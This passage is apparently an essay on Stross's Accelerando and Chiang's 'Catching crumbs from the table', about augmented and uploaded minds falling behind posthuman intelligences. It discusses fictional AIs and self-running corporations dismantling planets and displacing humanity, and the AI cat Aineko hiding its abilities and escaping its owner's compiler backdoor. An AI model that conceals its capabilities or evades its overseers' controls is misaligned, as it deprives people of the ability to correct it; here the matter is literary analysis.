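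The pace is also bad for Manfred. His later partner, Annette, complains to their employer, an Italian politician named Gianni, that Manfred is constantly on the edge of acute future shock. She has already warned that he will need a month in a clinic if Gianni keeps working him so hard. Gianni doesn't dispute this, but replies that the half-life of people in Manfred's line of work is down to six months and that Manfred has lasted far longer than anyone could expect.

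### The stolen glasses

In the third story, Gianni sends Manfred to Edinburgh with a message. On the way, a seventeen-year-old named Jack steals his glasses and the belt pouch that goes with them. Manfred sits on the cobblestones asking who he is. He soon remembers his first name, but not whom he was going to meet or why it was so important.

He can still do some things. When a nurse tells him to sign a confidentiality form, he immediately sees that he could lose his health benefits by writing about the hospital online, and he refuses to sign. He still has his curiosity, which Stross describes as almost all that is left of him. It leads him to follow some oddly dressed strangers across a park, and they turn out to be the people he came to see.

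They lend him another pair of glasses, and he downloads part of his backup, mostly his public opinions, because his personal memories stay locked until he can prove his identity. He feels as though he has lost fifty IQ points. He can no longer look at an idea from every angle at once, and he wonders whether this is what consciousness used to be like.

Jack, meanwhile, has put the glasses on. They talk to him, show him graphs and tell him to close a deal, and he soon turns up at the door of a church and announces that he is Manfred Macx. He knows about the minister's secret speculation in plutonium futures and can recite a business plan, although he doesn't know what a normal distribution is. He can use what Manfred's software produces without understanding it.

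Jack's sales pitch fails when he gets to the price. Manfred would have given the idea away, but Jack looks disgusted when he reaches the word "free" and loses track of what he was saying. Seconds later he is picking himself up off the church steps.

Annette finds Jack in a pub and buys the glasses from him for a couple of hundred euros. She puts them on to find out where Manfred might be, and tries to remember what she was doing in Edinburgh the day before. It makes her feel unclean, like snooping on a lover's email.

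Manfred's glasses hold his plans, contacts and many of his memories, along with a good part of his ability to reason, but at least some of his character is still in his head. His generosity doesn't transfer to Jack, and his curiosity survives without any equipment. The episode therefore doesn't fully support Stross's statement that the glasses "in a very real sense" are Manfred, whoever happens to be wearing them.

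### Otto's notebook

In *The extended mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers had already argued that part of a mind could be outside the head. They describe Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, as Robert Gu did. Otto writes down whatever he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere. When he wants to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, he finds the museum's 53rd Street address in his notebook and walks there. Inga wants to see the same exhibition and remembers the address.

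Everyone would agree that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers say the same is true of Otto, because his notebook does for him what memory does for her. Their principle is that if something outside the head does a job we would call thinking inside it, then it is part of the thinking. They allow that experiences may depend only on what is inside the head.

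They identify four features that make Otto's notebook a clear case:

- He consults it constantly, and rarely acts without it when it would be relevant.
- He can get at the information without difficulty.
- He automatically accepts what he reads there.
- He consciously accepted the information at some point in the past, which is why it is in the notebook.

Clark and Chalmers regard the fourth as debatable, since people may pick up some beliefs without noticing.

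Manfred's glasses easily meet the first two conditions. He wears them in bed and sometimes in the shower, and information appears in front of his eyes before he has to look for it. He generally meets the third as well, which made Pamela's attack possible. Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto would believe something that another person had slipped into his notebook, but they don't answer.

The fourth condition fits Manfred less well. Otto wrote down every entry himself, but Manfred's cameras record whatever is in front of him and his agents collect material he has never seen, so it would be odd to say he believes all of it. His stored plans and recollections are better candidates for belief because he once had them in mind.

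The conditions also help distinguish Manfred from Jack. Within minutes, Jack can easily access the information in the glasses and accepts whatever he gets from them. But he has no history with them and never endorsed the information they hold. Clark and Chalmers acknowledge in another footnote that a reader might prefer to leave history out of the definition. Jack would then come close to acquiring Manfred's beliefs just by putting the glasses on, which seems like a good reason to keep history in.

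Somebody could take Otto's notebook away, but Clark and Chalmers reply that Inga's memory isn't perfectly safe either, since a surgeon could tamper with her brain or she could get drunk. When Manfred loses his glasses, he similarly finds it like being drunk, but much less pleasant.

The main objection is that depending on something doesn't make it part of you. A diver will drown without her air tank, but the tank isn't part of her body. Critics add that the marks in a notebook mean nothing until somebody reads them, while a thought in Inga's head has meaning without a reader. They also say that Otto's brain makes all the decisions. Clark and Chalmers would answer that Otto and his notebook form a single system, so reading the notebook is more like remembering than like learning something from outside. But someone who doesn't already accept that premise has little reason to be persuaded.

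Manfred's glasses weaken part of the objection. They search, draft and check designs without waiting for anybody to read them, and while he is missing, his voicemail tries to cover for him. But the more they do by themselves, the more they resemble employees. Clark and Chalmers would accept even this, since they think some of a person's beliefs could be in a secretary or an accountant. Many people would think this takes the argument too far.

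The theft doesn't show whether the glasses are part of Manfred's mind, because he would be just as helpless if they were only a tool he couldn't do without. Either way, taking them harms him far more than an ordinary robbery would. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. The Edinburgh police in the novel also describe Jack's crime as harm to the person, calling it "hit-and-run amnesia".

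### Uploaded lobsters

The first uploaded minds in the book are California spiny lobsters. Researchers uploaded them one neuron at a time, mapping each neuron's connections and replacing it with electrodes that delivered the same output from a simulation, until the whole nervous system was running as software. The lobsters then absorbed a program that gave them language, escaped through the network and broke into the website of a Moscow computer club. In the opening story, they phone Manfred in bad English, and he thinks they are a Russian intelligence program that wants to defect.

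Uploading lets the lobsters live where animals can't. The investor Bob Franklin wants to put a self-building factory on a comet. The factory would be too far from Earth to control remotely, and sending people to run it for fifty years would cost too much, so Manfred offers him the lobsters as crew.

It also means that other people can own and copy them. Franklin's first thought is to buy the intellectual property from the company that made them. The lobsters know the danger, and point out to Manfred that a cereal company can't repossess his small intestine for digesting unlicensed food. When Manfred suggests that they post themselves on file-sharing networks so that nobody can delete them, one protests, "Am not open source!" They are horrified because anyone could then run a copy and do what they liked with it.

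Pamela mentions that the same laboratory hopes to sell uploaded cats to the Pentagon to guide bombs. Manfred asks her how she would like to wake up a thousand times inside a weapon and die each time. She answers that the cats are only software and could run again on another machine. Copying does not help a cat that is about to die in a bomb, and it lets the military kill the cat repeatedly.

Manfred gets the lobsters a fair deal by patenting the idea of lobster pilots for spacecraft and giving the patent away. He then tells Franklin to offer them an employment contract or drop the plan. Franklin protests that they may not be conscious. Manfred replies that people will say the same about Franklin when his body fails and he wants to be uploaded.

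Uploading moves the lobsters' minds out of their bodies without improving them much, as one would expect from Vinge's argument about the dog. Stross calls them dim-witted, and about nine years later they are singing to one another about being too slow for the world that people are making. The language program they absorbed has probably helped them more than uploading has.

### A dead man in other people's heads

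Franklin dies of a brain tumor before anyone can upload him properly. He leaves a couple of petabytes of recordings and a group of followers, the Franklin Collective, who are the strangers Manfred meets in Edinburgh. They run what survives of his personality on implants in their own brains. A member named Monica can be herself, or Franklin, or both at once, and two members can be Franklin at the same time. Sometimes asking one member a question amounts to asking all of them.

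This lets Franklin, who is dead, give advice and lets living people think together. But he exists only when others lend him part of their brains, and he has no other way to speak. Monica tells Manfred that she won't pass on Franklin's rude comments about Pamela. The members aren't entirely free either. Monica says anyone may leave, but they have to run Franklin regularly to keep the research money he left.

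Existing law doesn't fit any of these minds. Gianni wants equal rights for every thinking being, partly because current rules protect uploads with copyright instead of civil rights. The collective objects that his proposal still assumes one person per vote. Its members ask how many votes a group mind should have, and Manfred asks what should happen to Franklin's rights when they stop running him. He gets them to consider a provisional compromise, so he still has some say in the rules for minds that are becoming very different from his own.

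Jack eventually turns up at the collective's door. He says he was Macx for a little while, it hurt his head, and he now wants to be somebody else. Years later, a crew member called Jack, presumably the same person, is one of the best at running Franklin and is never himself in public.

### Amber

Manfred turns down brain implants when they first appear, saying he prefers equipment he can throw away. His daughter, Amber, has no memory of life without them. At six she can speak nine languages, only two of them human. She has processors outside her head linked directly to her brain, and they feel as natural to her as her lungs. At eight she can predict when her mother, Pamela, is about to hit her, and change what she is saying in time to avoid being hit.

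The implants let her attend to many things at once. When she needs to learn Islamic law in a hurry, she starts several copies of a program to study it and a different program to calm her down. When her father sends her a set of legal documents, her agents can search whole libraries of trade law and translate the Arabic, but she still finds the documents puzzling because, as Stross writes, "the bottleneck is comprehension."

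The documents give Amber a way to leave home. By signing them, she becomes the slave of a company in Yemen, and Pamela loses custody. A trust owns the company, but the company follows Amber's orders, so she is working for herself. She joins the Franklin Collective's mining expedition to Jupiter.

Pamela then converts to Islam so that Yemeni law will treat Amber as a Muslim and make the local imam responsible for her welfare. The nearest imam is Sadeq, an engineer and religious judge living alone on a small spacecraft near Jupiter. Amber fears he could make her install software in her implants that filters her ideas. "If I run that stuff, I'll end up believing it," she says.

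This is a greater danger than losing his glasses was for Manfred, because he could tell that something was missing. Egan's citizens have a rule built into their world that stops anyone from altering their minds without consent, but Amber has only the law, which her mother, Pamela, is good at using. Pamela has also threatened to disable Amber's language enhancements if she doesn't work on her grammar without them.

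Sadeq turns out to be thoughtful and polite, and he wants to hear Amber's side. But she notices that he has learned English the slow way, without a program, and this briefly frightens her. Before the call, Franklin, speaking through Monica, had told her to think like her father, and she thought of getting her own jurisdiction. When she asked how, he said the traditional method was to claim some land and become its king.

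### The starship

The collective wants to reach Jupiter partly because of a signal from space. The signal contains directions to the nearest router, a connection point for what the characters call the galactic internet. In the fifth story, Amber and her crew are on their way to the router, living as software on a tiny starship driven by lasers at Jupiter.

Sending their bodies on this trip would have taken more mass and supplies. Even the Jupiter expedition relied on teenagers because they need less food and air than adults, and it worked them twelve hours a day. A crew of software minds needs no food or air, weighs no more than the computer it runs on, and can have any surroundings it likes during the flight.

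In exchange, they depend on that computer for everything. On the mining ship, Amber had to do chores to earn bandwidth for her agents, but not to use her own brain. On the starship, every thought she has uses the ship's hardware, and she cannot leave it. The crew also rely on people at home to keep the lasers running. When Manfred lost his glasses, he was confused and slow, but he could still walk across a park and refuse to sign a bad contract. If the ship's computer fails, the crew will have no brains to fall back on, although the versions of themselves they left at home would survive.

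## Why do even augmented people fall behind in Accelerando?

The people at home do stop running the lasers, and the versions of the crew who stayed behind fare badly. The Pierre who stayed, whose copy is Amber's boyfriend on the starship, deleted his backups at home and killed himself. The Amber who stayed ruled a small moon of Jupiter and wore a crown full of processors and neural connections. She married Sadeq, had a son named Sirhan and went bankrupt. Debts in her world belong to a person's identity, so she escaped hers by joining a commune and accepting the commune's personality in place of her own. When the software Amber comes home after 28 years, Sirhan is suing her for the child support and compound interest that her other self owed.

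In *Accelerando*, augmented people fall behind too. Sirhan says an unaugmented human can't know how to invest in the new economy, but nearly everyone in his family is augmented, and by the 2070s they are all in trouble. Manfred uploaded himself at fifty and now lives as a flock of passenger pigeons, and Annette says his money is gone. Sirhan can send out temporary copies of himself, called ghosts, to do several jobs at once. His mother kept restarting his childhood in the hope of a better result, so he lived from two to seventeen several hundred times before he turned eighteen. He still tells his grandmother Pamela that his business is in ruins.

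### Economics 2.0

In a free market, people find out which businesses are worth running by starting many and watching most of them fail. In the middle of the century, according to Stross, "vast new intellects" close to the sun work out a theory of wealth, Economics 2.0, that avoids this waste. Companies and group minds that adopt it trade with one another as efficiently as possible. It spreads quickly because, as with telephones, each new adopter makes joining more worthwhile for the others. Capitalism collapses because it can't compete with Economics 2.0.

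Amber and Sadeq are late to join, partly because Sadeq is trying to reconcile the system with Islamic rules on contracts. Their kingdom's economy had depended on selling its moon's orbital energy and buying in brainpower. Now it is a backwater and can hardly afford to import anybody. They have Sirhan partly to add to the population.

Sirhan defines money in this economy as "quantized originality", meaning units of whatever lets one mind outmaneuver another. A clever trick is worth very little once a thousand rivals know it. Bailiffs therefore come to Saturn looking for Amber, whose cat, Aineko, they think knows something nobody else does. Sirhan supposes they wouldn't mind eating the crew's brains as well, but he says "obsolete food is stale food", and after so long away the crew may have little in their brains worth taking.

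The first people to upload for business reasons expected to get rich, because they could run faster than any rival with a body and copy themselves until they filled all the hardware they could get. But a thousand copies of an accountant can only do accounting, and the price of accounting falls. Sirhan says that uploads found their labor to be "a permanently deflating commodity". Vinge's dog has the same problem, since running it faster only produces more dog thoughts. The uploads also couldn't retrain, as people do when a factory closes. "You can't retrain as a seagull, can you," says Sirhan, who thinks retooling for Economics 2.0 is just as hard.

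People can take full part by adding further extensions to their minds, but Sirhan says these break the "narrative chain of consciousness". Ordinarily, the same person who buys a house remembers wanting it, worries about the price and may regret it later. With the extensions, many software agents exchange bids and requests, and only a log of the transactions remains of the buyer. Sirhan says this works very well, but "it isn't a conscious human being in any recognizable sense of the word."

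Stross doesn't explain why someone couldn't have the agents and keep the consciousness too. Presumably any deal that has to wait for a person to think it over goes to a competitor who doesn't wait. Even as a girl, Amber can't keep up with her own agents.

Partial augmentation is also dangerous. The bailiffs send a video of a pilot who seems drunk, and Sirhan remarks that Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease, which destroys the brain, is a common side effect of cheap treatments for working in Economics 2.0. The pilot in the video must be fake, since the ship has just braked hard enough to pulp a human body.

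### The Vile Offspring

The name "Vile Offspring" seems to come from Pamela, who is over eighty and has refused every implant. People eager to leave the human condition behind used to call posthumans their "mind children", and she says they were "more like Vile Offspring".

Some of their ancestors are people who uploaded and then kept altering themselves. Others are companies. In the first story, the fragments of a broken-up Microsoft have automated their legal work and create and swap subsidiaries so quickly that, when a tax demand arrives, the company that owes the tax no longer exists. Later, people give companies to artificial intelligences so that the law will recognize the AIs. By the time of the bailiffs, the companies no longer need people. Sirhan says they have absorbed a good deal of human nature and added some ethical patches, but are still limited liability companies underneath.

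Manfred may have contributed to this. *Speculations on the Future of Economic Models in the Wake of Trans/Posthuman* (Marszalski, 2021) describes a plan he once drew up with the Italian Communist Party in mind. It would have used a network of companies without staff to do the work of a central planner, and it could have outperformed any free market. Economics 2.0 is also a set of algorithms that allocate resources better than markets do. Stross doesn't say that one led to the other, but Pamela has some reason to claim that she always knew Manfred's ideas would backfire.

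The new minds need matter to run on, so they take the planets apart. In the seventh story, Mercury, Venus, Mars and the Moon are already disintegrating. Their matter becomes computronium, which is matter arranged so that all of it computes, and the aim is to store one bit in every atom. The finished structure will be a Matrioshka brain, a set of computing shells around the sun, nested like Russian dolls. Earth, which Stross compares to a historic building stranded in an industrial park, is still there at this point but is wreckage by the last story.

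Pamela compares what happened to the people living there to ethnic cleansing. First someone decides that a group is of little worth and herds it into a crowded place with few resources. Then they decide that even those resources are too good for it, and "bullets are cheaper than bread." She also mentions starvation in the midst of plenty and forced conversions. Pamela has held her grievances for decades, and Amber at first refuses to believe her. But Amber has seen the remains of other civilizations where something similar happened, and she soon comes to think that people have to get out.

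The Vile Offspring also reconstruct dead people from records and deport them to Saturn. Politicians and writers arrive as chattering ghosts, and white, mushroom-shaped pods grow their bodies. Some come from the Gilded Age, the last decades of the nineteenth century in America. Few people then left more than letters, photographs and official papers, so reconstructing them must take a lot of guesswork. Many of the dead might well have wanted another life, but they have no say in whether they get one or where they spend it.

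### A refuge at Saturn

Saturn is a sensible place to hide because the Vile Offspring have little use for it yet. Gravity at its cloud tops is only a little stronger than Earth's, and cities can float there under huge bags of hot hydrogen. The cities build more cities out of the atmosphere, and after a few decades they join into continent-sized slabs. The planet could eventually have nearly a hundred times Earth's surface area.

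Life there is fairly comfortable. Marszalski quotes the advice given to newcomers, which is that money still exists but food, water, air, power, ordinary clothes and housing are free. According to the same advice, nobody can truly take part in Economics 2.0 without "dehumanizing cognitive surgery", and signing a contract with anyone who has done so is like giving your bank details to the son of a Nigerian finance minister. Residents have advanced technology, including houses that assemble themselves from a fog of tiny robots and new bodies for people who have lost theirs. But they can't understand or contribute to the neighbouring economy, and nobody there consults them.

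The narrator and Amber differ on how long people can stay on Saturn. The narrator says the festivities there will last four old-fashioned human lifetimes before "the Demolition". Amber thinks they have a billion seconds at most, or about 32 years, before the Vile Offspring turn them all into computronium. She runs for the assembly with a party called the Accelerationistas and wants a state of emergency and an all-out effort to build a starship. Utopia or Dystopia's *Accelerando I* explains that the party is pushing for a referendum on leaving.

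Amber bases her case on her journey beyond the alien router, where she found Matrioshka brains that had used up the species that built them, leaving programs that ran slower and slower as they traded storage space for processing power. She thinks this is the normal fate of a civilization that turns its planets into computers. It stays close to its star, where messages travel quickly, and competition for resources eventually produces something that makes its creators obsolete. But she also thinks a few civilizations escaped, including whoever built the routers.

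Amber's argument is hard for voters to believe, especially if they died in 1890 and have just been resurrected. Annette, who runs the campaign, calls the swing voters "future-shocked, timid" and wants Amber to dress conservatively. They shop for about eight outfits because Amber plans to send partial copies of herself to every voter's door at the same time. The people who lived through the century are harder to win over, since they have seen so much propaganda that only the substance of her argument will reach them. Amber is better equipped for an election than any politician today, but she still has to persuade each voter individually.

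Sirhan instead wants to build an archive of human minds in which people could run copies of themselves for years, let each copy learn different skills, and then choose the version best suited to the world outside. He admits that this only solves the retraining problem for minds at the human level. The archive would let people become the best humans they could be, but the early uploads had already found that this wasn't enough. If the plan fails, he would send the archive off slowly on a comet with billions of people inside.

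### The cat

The family has lived for decades with Aineko, a mind greater than their own, without paying it much attention. Aineko begins as Manfred's robot pet, which he unpacks and recharges in his hotel room. Pamela says Manfred later reprogrammed it to lead Amber astray. It guards the launch codes for Amber's lasers, and it deciphers the alien message that tells her crew what they may find at the router. Sirhan took its departure on the starship without a backup as a sign that it wasn't very bright.

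Amber eventually tells him that Aineko is an artificial intelligence at least equal to a human, and asks why he thinks it keeps a cat's body. Aineko, who is trying out an orangutan's body, answers for him, "Because humans always underestimate anything that's small, furry, and cute."

Pamela also underestimates Aineko, although she is the most suspicious person in the family. She believes she has secretly controlled it for years through the Thompson hack, a real trick named after the programmer Ken Thompson. The hack targets the compiler, the program that turns the source code programmers write into something a machine can run. A compiler that has been tampered with can add a hidden trapdoor to everything it builds, so Amber could read every line of Aineko's source code and find nothing wrong. But Aineko regularly rebuilds its own software with a compiler it made itself, starting from the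 controller of an alarm clock.

Pamela's mistake does no harm this time. Aineko has lent its old cat body to the stowaway from the router, an alien financial scam that can infect Economics 2.0. Pamela knows this. She steals an old space capsule from Sirhan's museum, flies off with the stowaway on her lap and lets the bailiffs catch her. An explosion kills her, and Aineko predicts a market bubble and a crash within twelve hours.

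So an old woman with no implants does more to stop the bailiffs than her uploaded relatives can. She needs an alien's help, and she couldn't have done it twice. But the scam might spread through Economics 2.0 because everyone in it trades so fast. People who took a night to decide would at least have had time to become suspicious.

### Human or competitive

The story of the Macxes suggests an argument that doesn't depend on lobsters or routers:

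1. Minds compete, and the faster ones win.
2. Minds become faster by giving up human traits, such as a single stream of consciousness.
3. People can therefore stay human or stay competitive, but not both.

The uploads were fast and still lost, which counts against the claim that faster minds win. Economics 2.0 rewards having an idea before anyone else, and speed only helps a mind that can have the idea at all. The claim that more inventive minds win would fit the book better.

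The argument also holds only if there is something to compete for. In the first story, Manfred tells Pamela that allocating resources will stop being a problem within ten years. Marszalski traces Manfred's outlook to an essay by Robert Levin, who invented the word "agalmics" for the study of goods that aren't scarce. Levin's example is free software, because a programmer who gives a program away still has it and gains users who report its faults.

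Manfred turns out to be right about software but wrong about the hardware it runs on. Some minds can always use more hardware, whereas people stop eating when they are full. Marszalski says that energy and computing power are no longer scarce in Economics 2.0, but this is hard to reconcile with the demolition of four worlds to get more. The Vile Offspring are extremely rich, but their energy is still limited. Stross notes that lifting Jupiter's mass into orbit would take centuries even with all the sun's energy. A rough calculation gives a similar answer, since pulling Jupiter apart would take the sun's entire output for about 170 years.

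Even unlimited energy might not end the competition if money measures the ability to outmaneuver others, because people can't all be ahead of one another, even if they all have more food than before. But this scarcity depends on what the minds want and how much they have to fear from one another. In Chiang's story, greater minds and ordinary people live alongside each other in an economy of abundance without this contest.

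To support the claim that winning requires giving up human traits, Marszalski cites a 2004 essay by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who warned that artificial evolution might leave no niche for humanlike minds. Bostrom listed things that give human life much of its meaning, including humor, love, games, art and parenting. People enjoy these for their own sake, and a rival who spends no time on them has more left for work. This is plausible, but it doesn't show that these activities are useless to an inventive mind, since plenty of mathematicians and engineers have had good ideas while playing.

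Aineko is also a reason for doubt. The cat is cleverer than the people around it, but it makes jokes, takes offense, and sleeps for pleasure, though it doesn't need to. If these habits are real, a mind can be very capable without becoming a log of transactions. But they may be part of the disguise that makes people underestimate the cat. Stross allows either reading, so Aineko is inconclusive evidence.

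People might also stay as they are and own the fast minds, as shareholders today own companies whose work they couldn't do. Pamela remembers when corporations "were just things that did as we told them". In *Accelerando*, people lose this position because they let companies run themselves and can't judge the deals those companies offer. These are failures of law and oversight. Better rules might not have held for long against minds like these, but Sirhan's speech about human brains doesn't show that such rules were bound to fail.

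Finally, people have to choose between being human and being competitive only if losing is fatal. The losers on Saturn live fairly well until someone else wants the planet. Marszalski compares their refuge to what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the top, which could in principle call off the competition. The comparison doesn't really work, because a singleton would have to include the Vile Offspring, and Saturn's assembly has no power over the inner solar system.

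The people of Saturn have a better chance if they leave. *Survivor*, the last story in Stross (2005), opens in New Japan, a diamond cylinder more than ten light-years from Earth, where humans live now that the solar system is off limits. If Amber is right that the winners won't move far from their star, people who live far enough away can stay human without being competitive.

### An optimistic book?

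This ending could pass for a happy one. The online essay *Accelerando as a “Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff” Story* recommends the novel to people who want to imagine AI advancing gradually in a world with many competing powers. It describes the broad outline as fairly reasonable on those assumptions, but it also describes the assumptions as optimistic and such a world as unlikely. If so, real people might do worse than the Macxes.

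In May 2026, posting on the forum Hacker News as cstross, Stross told readers never to let anyone call *Accelerando* techno-optimistic or pro-AI. He wrote that by the end the whole human species is extinct, "surviving only as simulations/memories recalled by something arguably not alive." He added that where things were going had been obvious in the late 1990s, when he wrote the first story.

Accelerando is easy to read as cheerful because its worst events happen offstage. Manfred is funny and generous, the family squabbles over dinner under a dinosaur skeleton, and readers hear about the starvation and forced conversions in a few sentences from a grandmother nobody likes. A review on Worlds Without End criticizes the "comfortably shallow" characters, though it describes Amber and Sirhan as more complex than Manfred. The novel's argument depends on readers caring about the loss of something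 human, and they will care less if the characters don't seem to have much of it.

Kirkus Reviews thought Stross made economics seem almost as cool as the technology, which he does largely through jokes and comparisons. These scenes never show an Economics 2.0 trade that a reader could follow from beginning to end, and even Sirhan, who explains the system, can't take part in it. Campbell's warning to Vinge applies to economies as much as to minds, and Stross sensibly shows Economics 2.0 from the outside.

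His remark about extinction seems to clash with the opening of "Survivor", where the narrator mentions human beings and "carbon-based life". Perhaps he doesn't count these people as the same species. Amber and her crew came home as software, and the city on Saturn grew bodies for them in tanks. Many of their neighbors are the Vile Offspring's reconstructions of the dead. Pamela, who had one body and no backup, was already unusual there.

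## What can human scientists still do in Ted Chiang's story?

The human scientists in Ted Chiang's "Catching crumbs from the table" have run out of discoveries to make, but nobody threatens them, unlike the refugees on Saturn in *Accelerando*, who have to flee greater minds.

Chiang's one-page story in *Nature* has no plot and is written as an editorial in a future science journal that has received no original research for 25 years. Herche and Kern (2025), in *Scientists and Their Discoveries*, quote its central question of what human scientists are for when the frontiers of science have moved "beyond the comprehension of humans". The editorial's answer is hermeneutics, meaning that people can still try to interpret the metahumans' results even though they could not have produced them.

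### Why the journal has nothing to publish

Metahumans share their findings by digital neural transfer, without putting them into human language. Everyone else has to rely on translations, which baffle even the best human readers.

A good translation can still be baffling. A medieval scholar given a paper on gene editing in perfect Latin would know the grammar and many of the words, but he would never have heard of a gene, a molecule or a cell. The translator could add footnotes, but these would need explaining too, and the translator would end up teaching him several years of biology. The scholar could learn the biology, but the editorial's readers may not be able to learn the science being translated for them, however long they study.

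Human research can stop under these conditions without anyone banning it. Researchers need to know what others have found, or they will spend years on questions others have already answered. They also need to understand the latest instruments and methods. Once people can't follow the metahumans' work, they can't add to it, although they can still use what it produces.

### Texts, devices and distant laboratories

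The interpreters in the story study metahuman texts, metahuman devices and metahuman research facilities.

Studying the texts is a little like deciphering an ancient script. Michael Ventris deciphered Linear B, a script used in Bronze Age Greece, in 1952. Soon afterwards, archaeologists used his system to read a newly cleaned tablet and found the word for "tripod" next to a drawing of a three-legged pot. Ventris had not seen the tablet, so this was good evidence that he was right. Scientists interpreting the texts can get evidence more easily. If they think a passage predicts how a chemical will behave, they can test the chemical.

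Devices are harder to understand in one way, because nobody has even tried to explain them. 4 gravitons describes this part of the story's science as reverse engineering. Researchers have done something similar with the Antikythera mechanism, a corroded Greek device with bronze gears. X-ray scans showed that one gear probably had 223 teeth. Eclipses repeat in a cycle of 223 lunar months, so the gear was evidently used to predict them. The researchers could work this out because they already knew about the cycle. Someone who takes apart a metahuman device may measure every part without knowing what the measurements correspond to.

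Scientists who watch a metahuman research facility from outside have the least evidence, since they have neither an explanation nor an object to take apart. A seismologist can estimate the size of an underground nuclear test from thousands of kilometers away, but can learn very little from the tremor about how the bomb works. Similarly, scientists observing a metahuman experiment could learn that something new is possible, and perhaps roughly how much energy it takes.

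### Bronze and steel

Critics in the story call this a waste of time, like working on bronze when steel is already available. Even if the bronze workers succeed, their metal will be worse than the steel they could have used instead.

The editorial replies that humans and metahumans aren't competing. In an economy of abundance, interpreters don't have to sell their results or reach them first. This answers the worry that human scientists will lose their living, but not the worry that their work is pointless, since people who make bronze for fun don't advance metallurgy even though they aren't competing with steelworks.

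The claim that interpretation adds to human knowledge is stronger. A student who rediscovers a textbook theorem adds nothing to human knowledge, because many people already know it, but the first person to understand a metahuman result does add something. The critics and the editorial ultimately disagree about whose knowledge counts. The comparison to bronze is also poor, because the interpreters are trying to understand the more advanced science, which corresponds to steel.

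The editorial also expresses hope that people will notice applications that metahumans overlook. Humans could do this without being cleverer than metahumans at anything, as long as they wanted different things. In the 1990s, the maker of eflornithine knew that the drug cured sleeping sickness but stopped producing it for that purpose because the patients were too poor to pay. Metahumans might similarly pass over a treatment that would upgrade adults gradually, and so build a bridge between the two groups, because they have no use for it themselves.

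This hope has two problems. People could ask the metahumans for what they want, which would probably be quicker than finding it themselves. People also need to understand a discovery fairly well before they can see a new use for it, and they mostly lack that understanding.

### The parents' choice

No one already born can become a metahuman in the story, because the genetic treatment must be given before birth.

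Prospective parents therefore have to decide for their child. A child who gets the treatment may make discoveries that no ordinary person could, but will also have thoughts the parents can't follow. If the parents refuse it, they will be able to talk to their child, but the child can't become a metahuman later.

Immigrant parents face a milder version of this when their children go to school in a language the parents don't speak, but they can take evening classes, and their children can translate for them. The parents in Chiang's story have no such classes, and translation doesn't work. As with Egan's citizens, the species can keep pace even though every adult falls behind.

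### Is the editor convincing?

The editor has an interest in finding interpretation worthwhile, because the journal would have nothing to publish without it. The editor is the story's only speaker, so readers never learn whether metahumans find the interpretations accurate or even read them.

The original title of Chiang's one-page story, "Catching Crumbs from the Table", is discouraging. It recalls a passage in the Gospel of Matthew in which a woman begging for help says that even dogs eat the crumbs that fall from their masters' table. The story's later title, "The Evolution of Human Science", suggests that science has changed into something else and survived.

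The editor seems right that interpretation is real work with real results, but seems to be consoling readers about how much those results matter. A reader could accept every argument in the editorial and still find the situation sad.

Herche and Kern read the story in terms of power, saying it "narrates a constant state of being overpowered". They connect it to the work of Walter Mignolo, who has written about how European ways of knowing spread through colonialism. Mignolo asks who constructs knowledge, when and why. In the story, metahumans decide what to study and what form the answers take, and humans have to make do with whatever reaches them.

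This reading explains why the editorial is uncomfortable even though everybody in it is well off, but it fits less well in other respects. Colonial governments imposed their knowledge on people and often took their land, while the metahumans seem mostly to have left everyone else alone. The metahumans are also the children of ordinary human parents. Herche and Kern also argue that Chiang's fiction generally rejects the idea of discovery as conquest. Their main examples are "Exhalation", whose narrator dissects his own brain and learns that his universe is running down, and "Story of Your Life", in which a linguist learns to think in an alien language. Human interpreters who want only to understand would fit that argument too.

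### "Understand", from the inside

Chiang's earlier story "Understand" (1991) is narrated by Leon Greco, who suffers severe brain damage after falling through ice. Doctors give him an experimental hormone that regrows neurons, and he becomes far more intelligent than he was before the accident. He gets more of the hormone, evades the CIA and starts designing a new language because existing ones are too clumsy for his thoughts.

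Greco is treated as an adult, which is possible in the earlier story but not in the later one. He doesn't hate ordinary people, but he loses interest in them, which shows how a greater mind might stop explaining itself without meaning any harm. Reynolds, who had the same treatment, wants to use his intelligence to save the world. The two come to see each other as obstacles and fight, and Reynolds wins by getting Greco to understand a command that destroys his mind.

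Campbell's objection to stories about superhuman minds applies fully to "Understand". Chiang can say that Greco has grasped the pattern behind everything he has learned, but can't show readers the pattern. The editorial avoids this problem because its narrator doesn't understand the metahumans either.

### A physicist who interprets formulas

The physicist who writes the blog 4 gravitons finds the story's science "oddly familiar". He calculates scattering amplitudes, which are formulas for the probability that particles will collide in a particular way. Physicists can already get them from Feynman diagrams, a reliable but very inefficient method. He and his colleagues do a calculation the slow way, look for patterns in the answer, and use the patterns to find a shortcut. Sometimes they can prove a pattern always holds, and sometimes they assume it does and see what happens.

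A well-known case involves gluons, the particles that hold quarks together. At the simplest level of approximation, calculating a collision of six gluons takes 220 diagrams. In 1986, Stephen Parke and Tomasz Taylor found that for certain arrangements of the gluons' spins, the sum of these diagrams reduces to one short expression. They guessed that it would work for any number of gluons, and others proved it two years later.

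In a sense, the diagrams already contained the formula, just as the metahumans in Chiang's story already have every answer the interpreters are looking for. But nobody could use the formula until someone found it. The physicist says the truth may be "out there", but scientists need to get it "in here".

This is a good defense of interpretation as serious science, but the physicist has an easier job than Chiang's characters because humans invented Feynman diagrams and can check any step. One of his readers, who has an undergraduate degree in mathematics, suggested a closer match in a comment on the post: "The metahumans have arrived and you are one of them." The reader follows physics through papers and blogs and makes plausible guesses, but can't run the experiments.

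### The 722 manuscripts

Mathematicians found themselves in a position much more like the editor's on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts that an unreleased AI model had produced. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* explains that the manuscripts form 372 families, each of which may contain a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of reasoning by ChatGPT Pro, which paying customers can use.

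Hal Tasaki, a physicist at Gakushuin University in Tokyo, was one of the people affected. According to Toyo Keizai's *研究活動はAIに奪われるのか､それとも加速するのか*, he had been working on the Haldane conjecture, an open problem, for nearly forty years. Two of the manuscripts claimed to solve it.

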